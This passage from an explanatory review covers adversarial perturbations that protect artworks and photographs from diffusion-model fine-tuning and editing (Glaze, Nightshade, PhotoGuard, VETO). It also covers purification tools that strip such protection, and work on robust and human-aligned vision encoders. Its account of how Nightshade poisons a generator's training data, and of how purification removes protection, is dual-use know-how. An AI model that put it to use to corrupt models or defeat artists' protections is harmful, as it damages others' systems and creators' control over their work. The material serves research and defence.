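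Glaze, which Shawn Shan and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the pictures that go into this training. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how it works. The program makes a copy of the artwork in another style, x_T, and perturbs the original so that its features move towards those of the copy:

minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖², subject to D(x, x + δ) ≤ p

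Φ extracts the features, D measures how different two pictures look, and the user sets the limit p. (Martin and his co-authors write that Glaze maximises the distance to the copy, but a picture that moves towards its target must get closer to it.)

Suppose an artist paints cats in soft watercolour. Glaze compares her style with those of artists whose work is in the public domain. It picks a style different enough from hers to give strong protection, but similar enough to avoid visible noise. This might be the style of a painter who used thick oil strokes. If the two features are soft edges and thick strokes, her painting might be at (8, 1), the restyled copy at (2, 7) and the protected painting at (4, 5). The distance to the copy has fallen from 8.5 to 2.8. A person still sees a watercolour, but anyone who fine-tunes on the protected painting trains the denoiser to associate "sks" with signs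 of thick strokes. A request for a fox in her style then produces a fox with thick strokes. Glaze affects the denoiser by changing the encoder's output, so it can work only if the generator's encoder responds to the perturbation much as Φ does.

Other tools, such as Mist, aim at the denoiser itself. The simplest objective is to raise L(x + δ), the loss that fine-tuning tries to lower. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, argue that this produces a different error on each picture, so the generator learns no consistent distortion. They push the errors on all protected pictures in one direction. If r_p is the predicted noise minus the actual noise for a protected picture, and r_t is the same difference for a target image, they

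maximise (r_p · r_t) / |r_t|

With r_p = (1, 2) and r_t = (3, 4), the value is 11/5 = 2.2. If the perturbation changes r_p to (2, 3), it rises to 3.6. Making r_p equal to r_t might seem simpler, but the squared distance between them is

|r_p − r_t|² = |r_p|² − 2 r_p · r_t + |r_t|²

The first term on the right is the fine-tuning loss, so a tool that minimises the distance also tends to lower this loss, which makes the picture easier to learn.

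StyleProtect targets cross-attention layers, where the prompt's words affect the picture. Its developers gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts that combined five kinds of object with the names of 30 artists. The middle cross-attention layers responded more strongly to the names than to the objects, so the developers chose the four layers with the largest difference. But these layers may not respond to style alone, since a name such as Monet may evoke water lilies as well as brushwork.

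### Corrupting what a model learns about a word

Nightshade, from the same group as Glaze, targets the training of a generator on pictures and captions collected from the internet. As Martin and his co-authors describe it, the tool takes a picture of one thing, such as a dog, and has a generator make a picture of something else, such as a cat. It then perturbs the dog picture towards the cat picture's features:

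minimise ‖F(x_dog + δ) − F(x_cat)‖², subject to a limit on the size of δ

People and ordinary classifiers still recognise a dog, and the caption is still "dog". But the perturbation makes the encoder produce features close to a cat's, and the generator trains on those features together with the word "dog". This does lasting damage to the link between word and picture in the denoiser. Unlike Glaze, Nightshade needs a caption that names the original object, since pairing cat-like features with the caption "cat" would do no harm.

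Altered pictures do more damage when there are fewer clean pictures of the same concept. Suppose a feature is 1 for dogs, −1 for cats and −0.6 for the altered dogs. If 50 of 5,000 pictures with the caption "dog" are altered, the feature averages 0.98. If 50 of 100 are altered, it averages 0.2. Training does more than take averages, but the example shows why rare concepts are easier to corrupt. Martin and colleagues report that many concepts in a widely used training collection have relatively few pictures, so tens of altered ones can bias what a model learns. The damage also spreads to related words, so corrupting "dog" makes pictures of wolves and puppies worse too.

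### Blocking edits of one picture

Editing a photograph needs no training, so a protective perturbation has to work on a finished generator. *SPIN* (2026) sets out the general aim. An editor G receives a picture x, an instruction c and some random noise ω, and the owner wants its output to differ as much as possible from the edit it would have made:

maximise L( G(x + δ, c; ω), G(x, c; ω) ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

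L measures the difference between the two edited pictures. The owner can't solve this directly, because the instruction and the noise are unknown when the picture goes online. Computing slopes for the colour values also means working back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. *SPIN* reduces the work by estimating the finished edit from a single intermediate step.

PhotoGuard, the first tool of this kind, has a version that works back through the generation process and steers the output towards a target such as a black image. Its cheaper version attacks only the autoencoder's encoder E:

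minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖²

*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) uses the latent of a plain grey image as the target for this version. Suppose the latent of a cat photograph contains the numbers (1, −0.5), the grey image has (0, 0), and the perturbation moves the photograph to (0.2, −0.1). The squared distance to grey falls from 1.25 to 0.05. If someone then asks for a party hat on the cat, the denoiser receives a latent close to that of a plain grey image, with little information about the cat.

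The encoder was a natural first target because every edit in latent diffusion passes through it. It runs once, and its output does not depend on the instruction. Each cell of the latent also combines many colour values, so tiny changes to them can add up. *EditShield* (2023) also attacks the encoder, but pushes the latent away from the original picture's latent instead of towards a chosen target.

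### Why attention to the reference became a target

Newer editors can also take a person from one photograph and put them in a completely new picture. The new picture's tokens use attention to retrieve details from the photograph's reference tokens. Shifting the encoder's output does not directly disrupt this retrieval, and Grebe and his co-authors found that blocking such edits often required visible perturbations.

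A method called DeContext, from 2025, reduces the total attention that the new picture gives to the reference. VETO instead makes that attention unselective. If A_ij is the attention that token i gives to token j, the entropy of the attention from one group of tokens, a, to another, b, is

H(a→b) = −Σ_{i in a} Σ_{j in b} A_ij log A_ij

and VETO maximises

H(new picture → reference) + H(reference → new picture)

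For example, a token in the new picture may cover a spot where an ear should go, while only the first of the reference's four patches shows an ear. The token gives half its attention to the reference and the rest to other tokens. The first patch has a value of 10 for signs of an ear, and the other three patches have 0.

| Attention to the four reference patches | Total | Entropy | Signs of an ear retrieved |
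|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: 0.47, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 4.7 |
| Less attention: 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| Spread evenly: 0.125 each | 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.25 |

In the second row, the token retrieves a little information, all from the ear. In the third row, it retrieves information from the ear mixed with equal parts of everything else. Grebe and his co-authors tested the difference by replacing only the objective in VETO. Reducing the attention instead of spreading it raised the share of successful edits by 5 percentage points on one editor and 19 on another.

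VETO computes the perturbation without guessing the future instruction. It leaves the instruction empty and uses a noisy version of the protected photograph in place of the unfinished new picture. The computation takes 100 gradient steps, or about 70 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics processor.

### VETO's results

The main test used FLUX.2, a publicly downloadable image editor, with its 32 billion weights compressed to 4 bits each. It covered 300 tasks, from harmless edits to defamation and graphic violence. Half changed something within the original scene, and the other half moved the subject into a new one. An edit counted as successful only if it carried out the request, made no other important change, kept the subject's identity and had no major defects. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and one of ten human judges assessed each result.

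VETO, with a budget of 4 out of 255, reduced the share of edits that succeeded from 81% to 3.3% when judged by Gemini, and from 89% to 4% when judged by people. Grebe and colleagues gave each method the budget that best balanced strong protection with little visible change. The last column instead shows the results with a budget of 4 for every method.

| Method | Chosen budget | LPIPS | Successful edits, judged by Gemini | Successful edits, judged by people | Judged by Gemini at a budget of 4 |
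|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 81.0% | 89.0% | 81.0% |
| PhotoGuard (encoder) | 12 | 0.23 | 12.0% | 9.3% | 48.3% |
| EditShield | 8 | 0.17 | 5.7% | 9.7% | 24.7% |
| DeContext | 32 | 0.22 | 31.3% | 44.3% | 62.3% |
| VETO | 4 | 0.05 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 3.3% |

The older encoder methods blocked most edits, but needed two to three times the budget. DeContext's result is partly due to the short computation. Its developers used 800 steps. In a smaller test with 30 pictures at a budget of 32, going from 100 to 800 steps reduced successful edits from 40% to 6.7%, but also made the perturbation much more visible, with an LPIPS of 0.51.

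A strict definition of a successful edit can make protection look better than it is, since an edit with ugly artefacts counts as blocked even if the picture still embarrasses someone. In a separate study, five people explained why they rejected FLUX.2's edits of VETO-protected pictures. In 95% of the ratings, they reported a failure other than visual defects, such as a missing edit or a changed identity. Repeating an edit five times with different noise raised the chance of at least one success to 7.3%.

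The main test used synthetic pictures to avoid harmful edits of real people. On 40 real photographs, VETO cut the share of successful edits from 75% to 2.5%. It was less effective against FIBO-Edit, an editor with 8 billion weights that also works from a written description of the picture. VETO needed a budget of 12 there, and 10% of edits still succeeded when judged by Gemini and about 15% when judged by people, compared with 58% and 72% without protection.

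Protecting a photograph can't stop an image editor from drawing what the prompt describes. When Grebe and his co-authors protected a photograph of a wine glass, the editor still drew a wine glass because the prompt asked for one. This limitation matters less for a private person's face, which is hard to describe in words.

### Does the model see a different picture?

Protective perturbations are sometimes said to make the model see a different picture from the one people see. With Nightshade, for instance, people would see a dog where the model sees a cat. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma tested how far protected pictures move in a network's representation. They used four versions of each of nine pictures: unprotected, with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They recorded the network's features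 for all 36 and projected them onto a plane, where pictures with similar features are placed close together.

The pictures grouped by content, with the protected versions of each picture near the original. The type of protection made a difference only within each group. Versions with both kinds of protection overlapped with the Glaze versions, so Glaze, which was added last, seemed to dominate. The network's second and third layers responded most strongly to the perturbations, and its deeper layers hardly responded at all. On this evidence, the network still represents a protected picture of a dog much like the original, with a small shift.

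The network was the encoder of LightShed, a system for detecting protective perturbations. An image generator's encoder could respond differently, especially if the protection tool computed the perturbation on that encoder. Most networks would probably also group these pictures by content, because four versions of one picture share nearly all their colour values, while nine different pictures have little in common. Even a small shift can affect a generator, since fine-tuning adjusts the weights to whatever the protected pictures have in common. The finding is evidence against a complete change of content, but it doesn't show that the perturbations are harmless.

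VETO's perturbation prevents the editor from searching the reference properly, so it doesn't depend on a change of content. A better test of the claim would measure how far protection shifts a picture in a generator's own latents and denoiser features, and compare that shift with the distance to pictures of the intended target.

### JPEG compression and cropping

A protected picture rarely reaches an editor exactly as its owner saved it, because websites compress and resize uploads and users crop them. JPEG compression saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice, and protective perturbations are meant to be hidden in that same detail.

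Grebe and his co-authors measured how much protection against FLUX.2 edits remains after pictures are processed. The table gives successful edits to protected pictures as a percentage of successful edits to unprotected pictures processed the same way, so 100% means the protection has no effect.

| Method and budget | LPIPS | Unprocessed | Cropped | JPEG | JPEG, then resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
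| VETO, 4 | 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 102% |
| VETO with transformed copies, 8 | 0.19 | 3% | 30% | 49% | 55% |
| VETO with transformed copies, 16 | 0.42 | 2% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| DeContext with transformed copies, 32 | 0.27 | 36% | 42% | 43% | 50% |

The fall from 81% to 3.3% therefore applies only to pictures that reach the editor unchanged. At that budget, ordinary compression removed practically all the protection. To make it last, the researchers computed the perturbation on several transformed copies at once:

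maximise (1/n) Σ_T H(T(x + δ))

where H is VETO's entropy objective and each of the n transformations T leaves the picture alone, crops it, resizes it, rotates it or compresses it. A perturbation that scores well has to work on all these versions. The cost is visibility. At a budget of 16, protection survived fairly well, but the LPIPS was about eight times that of the original VETO perturbation. An owner must therefore choose between a change that people barely see and one that survives an upload.

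Image processing can also weaken protection against fine-tuning. According to Martin and his co-authors, Glaze keeps some of its effect after compression and moderate resizing. Park and her co-authors note that perturbations computed without accounting for processing lose much of their protective effect even after JPEG compression. They include compression, resizing and added noise when they train their own tool.

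### Access to the target model

Computing a perturbation for any of these objectives requires gradients, so it requires access to a model's weights. Grebe and his co-authors used FLUX.2's weights, then applied the same perturbations to four other versions without recomputing them.

| Version of FLUX.2 | Successful edits, no protection | Successful edits, VETO |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 76.7% | 6.0% |
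| Turbo, a faster version | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuned to a painter's style | 66.7% | 1.3% |
| Klein-4B, a smaller model of the same family | 70.0% | 4.3% |

This is useful because people often run modified versions of a downloaded model. But all four models belong to one family and probably share much of their design and training. To cover FIBO-Edit as well, the researchers computed a single perturbation from the slopes of both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. With a budget of 12, it reduced successful edits to 1.7% on FLUX.2 and 7.7% on FIBO-Edit. Since the perturbation was computed from both models, these results don't show that it transfers to an unknown one.

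Many of the most capable editors run only as online services, and their weights are secret. *EditShield* lists protection against such services as a limitation. Grebe and his co-authors don't consider these services because they can refuse harmful requests, whereas someone who runs a downloaded editor faces no such check. New models are also a difficulty, because an owner can recompute the protection when one appears but can't replace the copies that others have already saved.

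### Can protection make edits better?

Some results suggest that a protective perturbation can even help the person editing the image. For *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) edited protected and unprotected versions of photographs and paintings with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used CLIP and a related model to score how well each result matched the prompt. For photographs with PhotoGuard, the protected version matched at least as well in 54% to 68% of cases. When the prompt asked for a new artistic style, the figure rose to 68% to 78%. For paintings with Glaze or Mist, it was 54% to 57%.

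According to the researchers, a diffusion model treats the perturbation as noise to remove and fills the noisy areas with new content based on the prompt. The edited pictures also looked realistic, which PhotoGuard was supposed to prevent.

But the scores alone don't show that protection failed. If protection had no effect on how well an edit matched the prompt, the protected version would still score at least as well about half the time, so the results for Glaze and Mist are close to no effect. More importantly, an edit should keep something of the original photograph as well as match the prompt. If someone turns a photograph of a girl outside a cabin into "two cats lounging on a couch", a generator that has lost the photograph may match the prompt better than one that tries to keep it. Tang and colleagues argue that the results still shared content with the originals, but their scores don't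 measure this. The test of VETO did require the subject to stay recognisable, and by that standard PhotoGuard's encoder method blocked most edits on FLUX.2 at a budget of 12. Glaze is a defence against fine-tuning, which Tang and colleagues' experiment didn't include.

### The dispute over reliability

Purification, the deliberate removal of a protective perturbation, is a more serious challenge. In 2023, the developers of IMPRESS, a purification method, reported that it could partly undo Glaze. Members of the Glaze team published a reply in which, according to Martin and his co-authors, they objected that IMPRESS works less well against carefully tuned protection or under the conditions in which companies collect pictures.

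In a 2024 study, Robert Hönig, Javier Rando and colleagues argued more broadly that *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. The argument about realistic conditions is weaker here, because someone copying one artist has only a few pictures to process. Martin and his co-authors summarise tests of purification in which people sometimes couldn't reliably tell a purified picture from the unprotected original. Flat, evenly coloured pictures were easier to purify than heavily textured ones.

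An artist can't strengthen the perturbation without spoiling the picture, while someone trying to remove it can use as much computation as they need. The artist also has to act first, so a picture posted today must withstand every removal method developed later.

LightShed, which Hannes Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, detects and removes protective perturbations. It worked on perturbations from several tools, including Glaze and Nightshade, and on pictures with more than one kind. Martin and his co-authors attribute this to regular patterns that recur across protected pictures. In their later analysis, they added perturbation patterns from each tool to a clean picture at various strengths. LightShed flagged 50% of the Glaze patterns, 94% of the Nightshade patterns and all the combined patterns, so using both tools made protection easier to detect.

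These figures may not match the rates for whole pictures from the tools, because the researchers had partly masked the patterns. LightShed also flagged 77% of pictures with ordinary random noise, a higher share than for pictures treated with Glaze, so a positive result doesn't prove that a picture is protected. For artists, though, removal matters more than detection, and a false alarm does little harm to the person collecting pictures.

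### Why an average can mislead an artist

Most tests report an average over many pictures, but an artist needs to know whether a particular picture is safe. Kang and her co-authors protected 300 artworks with six methods at nine strengths, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each protected work and measured how well it imitated the style. Their score is the fraction of the improvement from fine-tuning on the original that the protection prevents. A score of 0 means the protection had no effect, and 1 means the imitation is no better than before fine-tuning. For example, if similarity to the artist's style is 0.2 before fine-tuning, 0.6 after fine-tuning on the original and 0.3 after fine-tuning on the protected copy, the protection has prevented 0.3 of the 0.4 improvement, for a score of 0.75.

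The same method at the same strength gave very different scores for different artworks. Chance differences between training runs were too small to explain this. Works that were hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with the others, so the difficulty depends largely on the artwork.

Five raters helped set a passing score, at which about half the generated pictures had lost the style or were too distorted to use. When every artwork got the same method and strength, with an average limit of 0.15 on LPIPS, a measure of visible change, 18% of the works fell short on one measure of style, as did 48% of the hardest quarter. Kang and colleagues then built PATINA, a tool that makes one short trial perturbation, predicts how well each method would work and picks the weakest one that should pass. At the same average visibility, about 4% of the works fell short, and 3% of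 the hardest quarter. The prediction takes less than a third of the computation of one fine-tuning run, and the tool warns the artist if no method is likely to succeed.

Protection has also become faster. Earlier methods take from seconds to almost half an hour to compute a perturbation for one picture. Park and her co-authors trained a small diffusion model that generates one directly in about a second. They compared it with nine earlier tools by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on paintings protected with a perturbation budget of 12.

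| Protection | LPIPS | Similarity to the artist's style after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.379 |
| PhotoGuard, the best earlier tool | 0.115 | 0.254 |
| New tool at reduced strength | 0.123 | 0.207 |
| New tool at full strength | 0.164 | 0.156 |

The fine-tuned generator reproduced people more recognisably from face photographs protected by one of the nine earlier tools than from unprotected ones (0.498 against 0.443 on a combined score). Park and colleagues computed their perturbations on the same generator that they then fine-tuned, which is the easiest case for protection.

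Both studies mainly used versions of Stable Diffusion that are several years old, so their results may not carry over to current generators. Better tools have not settled the dispute about purification either. Kang and her co-authors report that when an imitator applies strong purification, most of the protection disappears and few artworks exceed the passing score with any of the methods they tested.

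## Can models be trained to see more as people do?

In the experiments with metamers and robust networks, training on adversarially altered pictures brought networks somewhat closer to people. This method, called adversarial training, is designed only to make networks resist such alterations, so any likeness to people is a side effect. A newer method trains networks on people's judgements of similarity specifically to make them more like people.

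### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each picture as it is. Adversarial training lowers the loss after an attack has altered the picture. If θ stands for the network's weights, the aim is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the most harmful perturbation within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the harm. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Aleksander Madry and colleagues with this formulation and with the budget of 8 out of 255 that became standard for CIFAR-10.

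For example, a classifier might describe each picture with two numbers, x, and label it "cat" if the score s = w · x is positive. For a picture of a cat, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). In this example, the weights w are (1, 2), the picture x is (1, 0.2), and a perturbation can change each number by at most 0.3. Both weights are positive, so the worst perturbation lowers both numbers by 0.3. The table compares one step of each kind of training, with a step size of 1.

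| | Ordinary step | Adversarial step |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | (1, 0.2) | (0.7, −0.1) |
| Score | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Slopes for the weights | (−0.20, −0.04) | (−0.26, 0.04) |
| New weights | (1.20, 2.04) | (1.26, 1.96) |

The attack can turn the second number negative, so adversarial training lowers the weight on it, while ordinary training raises that weight.

In a deep network, the worst perturbation has no simple formula, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. Reznik and colleagues compared people with four robust classifiers trained against three attack steps per picture, which takes four gradient calculations per training step instead of one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that several standard methods use ten attack steps on CIFAR-10. It also describes robust overfitting, in which accuracy on altered test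 pictures peaks partway through training and then falls, so training for longer can make a network easier to mislead.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Testing with a weak attack overestimates it. *Auto-ART* reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and found many overestimates of more than 10 percentage points.

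RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Test | Budget | Most robust model, unaltered pictures | Most robust model, under attack | Average loss of ordinary accuracy, all robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
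| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable, because Bunzel could compare each of the 30 models with the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same design. For CIFAR-100, this was possible for only 10 of the 38 models, and those 10 lost an average of 14.0 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so more robust ones may exist.

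### Why robust slopes look meaningful

Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy is inherent, not a fault of the training method. A simplified example shows how this can happen and why a robust network's slopes tend to look meaningful to people.

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by colour values that average above mid-grey for cats and equally far below it for dogs. Each value varies independently with a standard deviation of 40. The averages are 2 away from mid-grey for 1,000 weak values and 20 away for 10 strong ones. An attack that can change each value by up to 4 can shift the weak values' average for cats from 2 above mid-grey to 2 below it, but can only reduce the strong values' average from 20 above to 16 above.

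| Values used | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 weak | 94% | 6% |
| 10 strong | 94% | 90% |
| All, with the best weights for unaltered pictures | 99% | 41% |

A classifier trained only for accuracy uses all the values. One trained to resist the attack does better if it ignores the weak ones, though this lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures by 5 points. The weak values correspond to the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

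In a classifier like this, the slope of the score for each colour value is its weight. The ordinary classifier has nonzero slopes at 1,010 places, most of them where no person would see a difference between cats and dogs. The robust classifier has them only at the 10 places where the difference is large. In photographs, such places are more likely to lie along contours or on parts such as ears, so changing a photograph by following a robust network's slopes tends to add recognisable pieces of an animal.

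Real networks are more complex than weighted sums, and a network with meaningful slopes may still not categorise pictures as people do. In a 2020 experiment described by Reznik and colleagues, Golan and colleagues generated small pictures that two networks classified differently. When only one network was robust, people's answers tended to match that network's. When both were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the picture.

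### Robust encoders trained on captions

An attack on an encoder such as CLIP can aim to move its features as far as possible. Adversarial training then becomes

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖φ_θ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

where φ₀ is the original encoder, kept frozen, and φ_θ is the copy in training. Christian Schlarmann, Matthias Hein and colleagues tuned CLIP this way in 2024. The method needs no labels or captions. It also keeps the features of unaltered pictures close to the originals, so a chatbot built on the original CLIP can use the robust copy without retraining.

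Bunzel's figures cover only classifiers, so they don't show what an encoder loses from this. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Croce, Schlarmann and others as evidence that adversarial training can bring networks closer to biological vision. But Reznik's group tested only classifiers, so it is unclear whether robust caption-trained encoders would disagree with people about categories as much as those classifiers did.

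### Training on human similarity judgements

Collecting enough human judgements to train a large network directly would be slow and expensive. The THINGS collection now has 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people, but they cover only 1,854 photographs, one for each kind of object. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues extended these answers to ImageNet with a method called AligNet, described in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025).

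They first made a teacher model from a large SigLIP encoder by fitting a linear transformation of its features to the human answers. The target was an estimate of how likely people were to choose each picture, so the teacher also learned where people are unsure. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%; the ceiling was about 67%. They then used the teacher's features to sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters, and drew 10 million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they recorded the teacher's probability that each pair was the most similar.

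Finally, they tuned other encoders, the students, to give the same probabilities. If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q the student's, the loss for one triplet is

L = Σ p log(p / q)

Suppose the teacher gives 0.8 to the pair fox and cat and 0.1 to each of the other two pairs. The student gives 0.3 to fox and cat, 0.5 to fox and starfish, and 0.2 to cat and starfish, so the loss is 0.55. If tuning changes the student's values to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.09. A second term penalises weights for moving far from their starting values, which helps preserve the effects of the student's earlier training.

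As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues also tuned the students to imitate a SigLIP teacher that had not been fitted to human answers.

| Student | Agreement with people before | After imitating the unfitted teacher | After AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

About half of ViT-B's gain came just from imitating SigLIP. DINOv2 got slightly worse when it imitated the teacher that hadn't been fitted to human answers, so its gain depended on those answers.

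The researchers also collected new judgements from 473 people on ImageNet pictures. For triplets from three broadly different categories, the tuned students chose the majority's answer 66% to 69% of the time, while individual people matched the majority of the others 62% of the time. A model that predicts typical choices can match the majority more often than a person with individual tastes does, but this doesn't make it better at the task, which has no right answer. The tuned students also tended to be less sure about triplets that people took longer to answer. For the broad categories, the correlation between uncertainty and response time rose from at most 0.18 before tuning to about 0.5 after it.

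Tuning helped with other tasks too. With only one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of student and data set. The students also got better at recognising unfamiliar members of a category, such as dogs of breeds that were missing from the labelled examples. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks often get wrong, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 points. The gains were smaller for corrupted pictures and for drawings and sculptures, where the SigLIP students got slightly worse.

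### Similarity that depends on context

AligNet still gives each pair of pictures one fixed similarity, but for people the similarity depends on what else is in view. In April 2026, *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* added this dependence. If x̃ᵢ and x̃ⱼ are the features of two pictures, after a learned linear transformation and scaling to length 1, their similarity in the context of a third picture c is

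s(i, j | c) = x̃ᵢᵀ A_c x̃ⱼ

A small network computes the matrix A_c from the context picture's features, and A_c determines how much each direction counts.

One of the paper's examples has a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Suppose the first feature measures signs of an animal and the second signs of a vehicle, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If adding a picture of a deer as context doubles the weight of the animal feature and halves that of the vehicle feature, the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out. The person who judged these pictures next to a deer also chose the canoe as the odd one out.

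The data came from an experiment in which people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers grouped the two chosen pictures with one unchosen picture, which they treated as the odd one out, and used the central picture as context.

| Encoder | Agreement, unchanged | With a fixed transformation | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
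| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context helped every encoder, including those already tuned with AligNet. With context, earlier tuning with AligNet added almost nothing for SigLIP but still added 13 points for ViT.

Part of the gain may come from how the triplets were made. The "odd" picture is always one that the person found less similar to the central picture, so a model could score well by finding the picture least like the central one, without comparing the other two with each other. The paper acknowledges that nobody asked people whether the two chosen pictures resembled each other. The formula also gives a pair of pictures the same value in either order, so it can't reproduce the asymmetry that Tversky described.

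### Does one kind of likeness bring the others?

Tuning on similarity can make a network's categories more like human concepts in another way. One theory holds that human concepts form convex regions, so that anything between two examples of a concept also belongs to it. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) tested networks for this property in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*. They linked each picture to its ten nearest neighbours in a network's representation, found the shortest path between two pictures of the same category, and counted how many pictures along it belonged to that category.

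Fitting six pretrained networks to human odd-one-out choices raised their agreement with people by 13.7 points on average and their convexity by 3.1. Tuning the networks on ImageNet labels raised convexity by 26.9 points but agreement by only 0.6 on average, and agreement fell in three of the six networks.

The link between similarity to people and resistance to perturbations is less clear. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared many vision models on tests of similarity to people and attacked them with AutoAttack. On average, the more human-like models were only slightly more robust, although a few of the tests predicted robustness well. A correlation across models can't show how tuning would affect any one model.

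A direct test would attack the same encoder before and after tuning on human similarity judgments, with the same attack budget each time. No one seems to have published such a test. The ImageNet-A result is not a substitute, because those photographs contain no computed perturbation. There is also little reason to expect the tuned encoder to resist attacks well, since AligNet never trains a student on perturbed pictures.

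Muttenthaler and colleagues do compare their method with adversarial training on unaltered pictures, using the same size of vision transformer.

| Training of ViT-B | Standard ImageNet test | Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | Drawings, sculptures and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.7% | 11.3% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial training | 73.4% | 8.8% | 50.7% |
| Labels, then AligNet | 77.6% | 15.2% | 40.2% |

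Adversarial training helped most with drawings and sculptures but made the network worse on difficult photographs, while AligNet helped with both. The first two rows come from another team's study, so small differences between the rows may be due to differences in set-up.

It is also uncertain whether robust networks make errors more like people's. None of these studies reports error consistency for a network before and after adversarial training. The experiment by Reznik and colleagues comes closest, but it measured agreement about pictures that have no correct label. Even when all ten people who saw a picture chose the same category, the four robust classifiers agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. These pictures were built to make pairs of those classifiers disagree. On the same set, 17 other robust networks agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed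 with people. Adversarial training had evidently not led these networks to categorize pictures the same way as one another or as people.

### Reasons not to copy people

A network that predicts how people will judge pictures is useful for picture search and for research in which it stands in for human raters. For other tasks, judging as people do can be a disadvantage. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions and may differ between cultures, so perfect agreement may not be desirable. Dorszewski and colleagues add that training only for agreement can make a network lose properties that are needed for other tasks but not for the odd-one-out test.

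Patterns that people can't see may also be worth using. If nobody has a motive to tamper with the pictures, a classifier that uses these patterns is more accurate, like the one in the example that used all 1,010 values.

A model that makes different mistakes from people can also catch what they miss. Suppose a doctor and a model each overlook 10 of 100 tumours. If their errors are unrelated, the model will find about 9 of the 10 that the doctor overlooked, but it will find none of them if it overlooks the same 10.

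However, differing from people is not valuable in itself. DT Next gives the example of a medical system that learns to associate flaws in scans with a disease. Such a system would disagree with doctors for a bad reason, and its disagreement would help only if someone could find out which was right.
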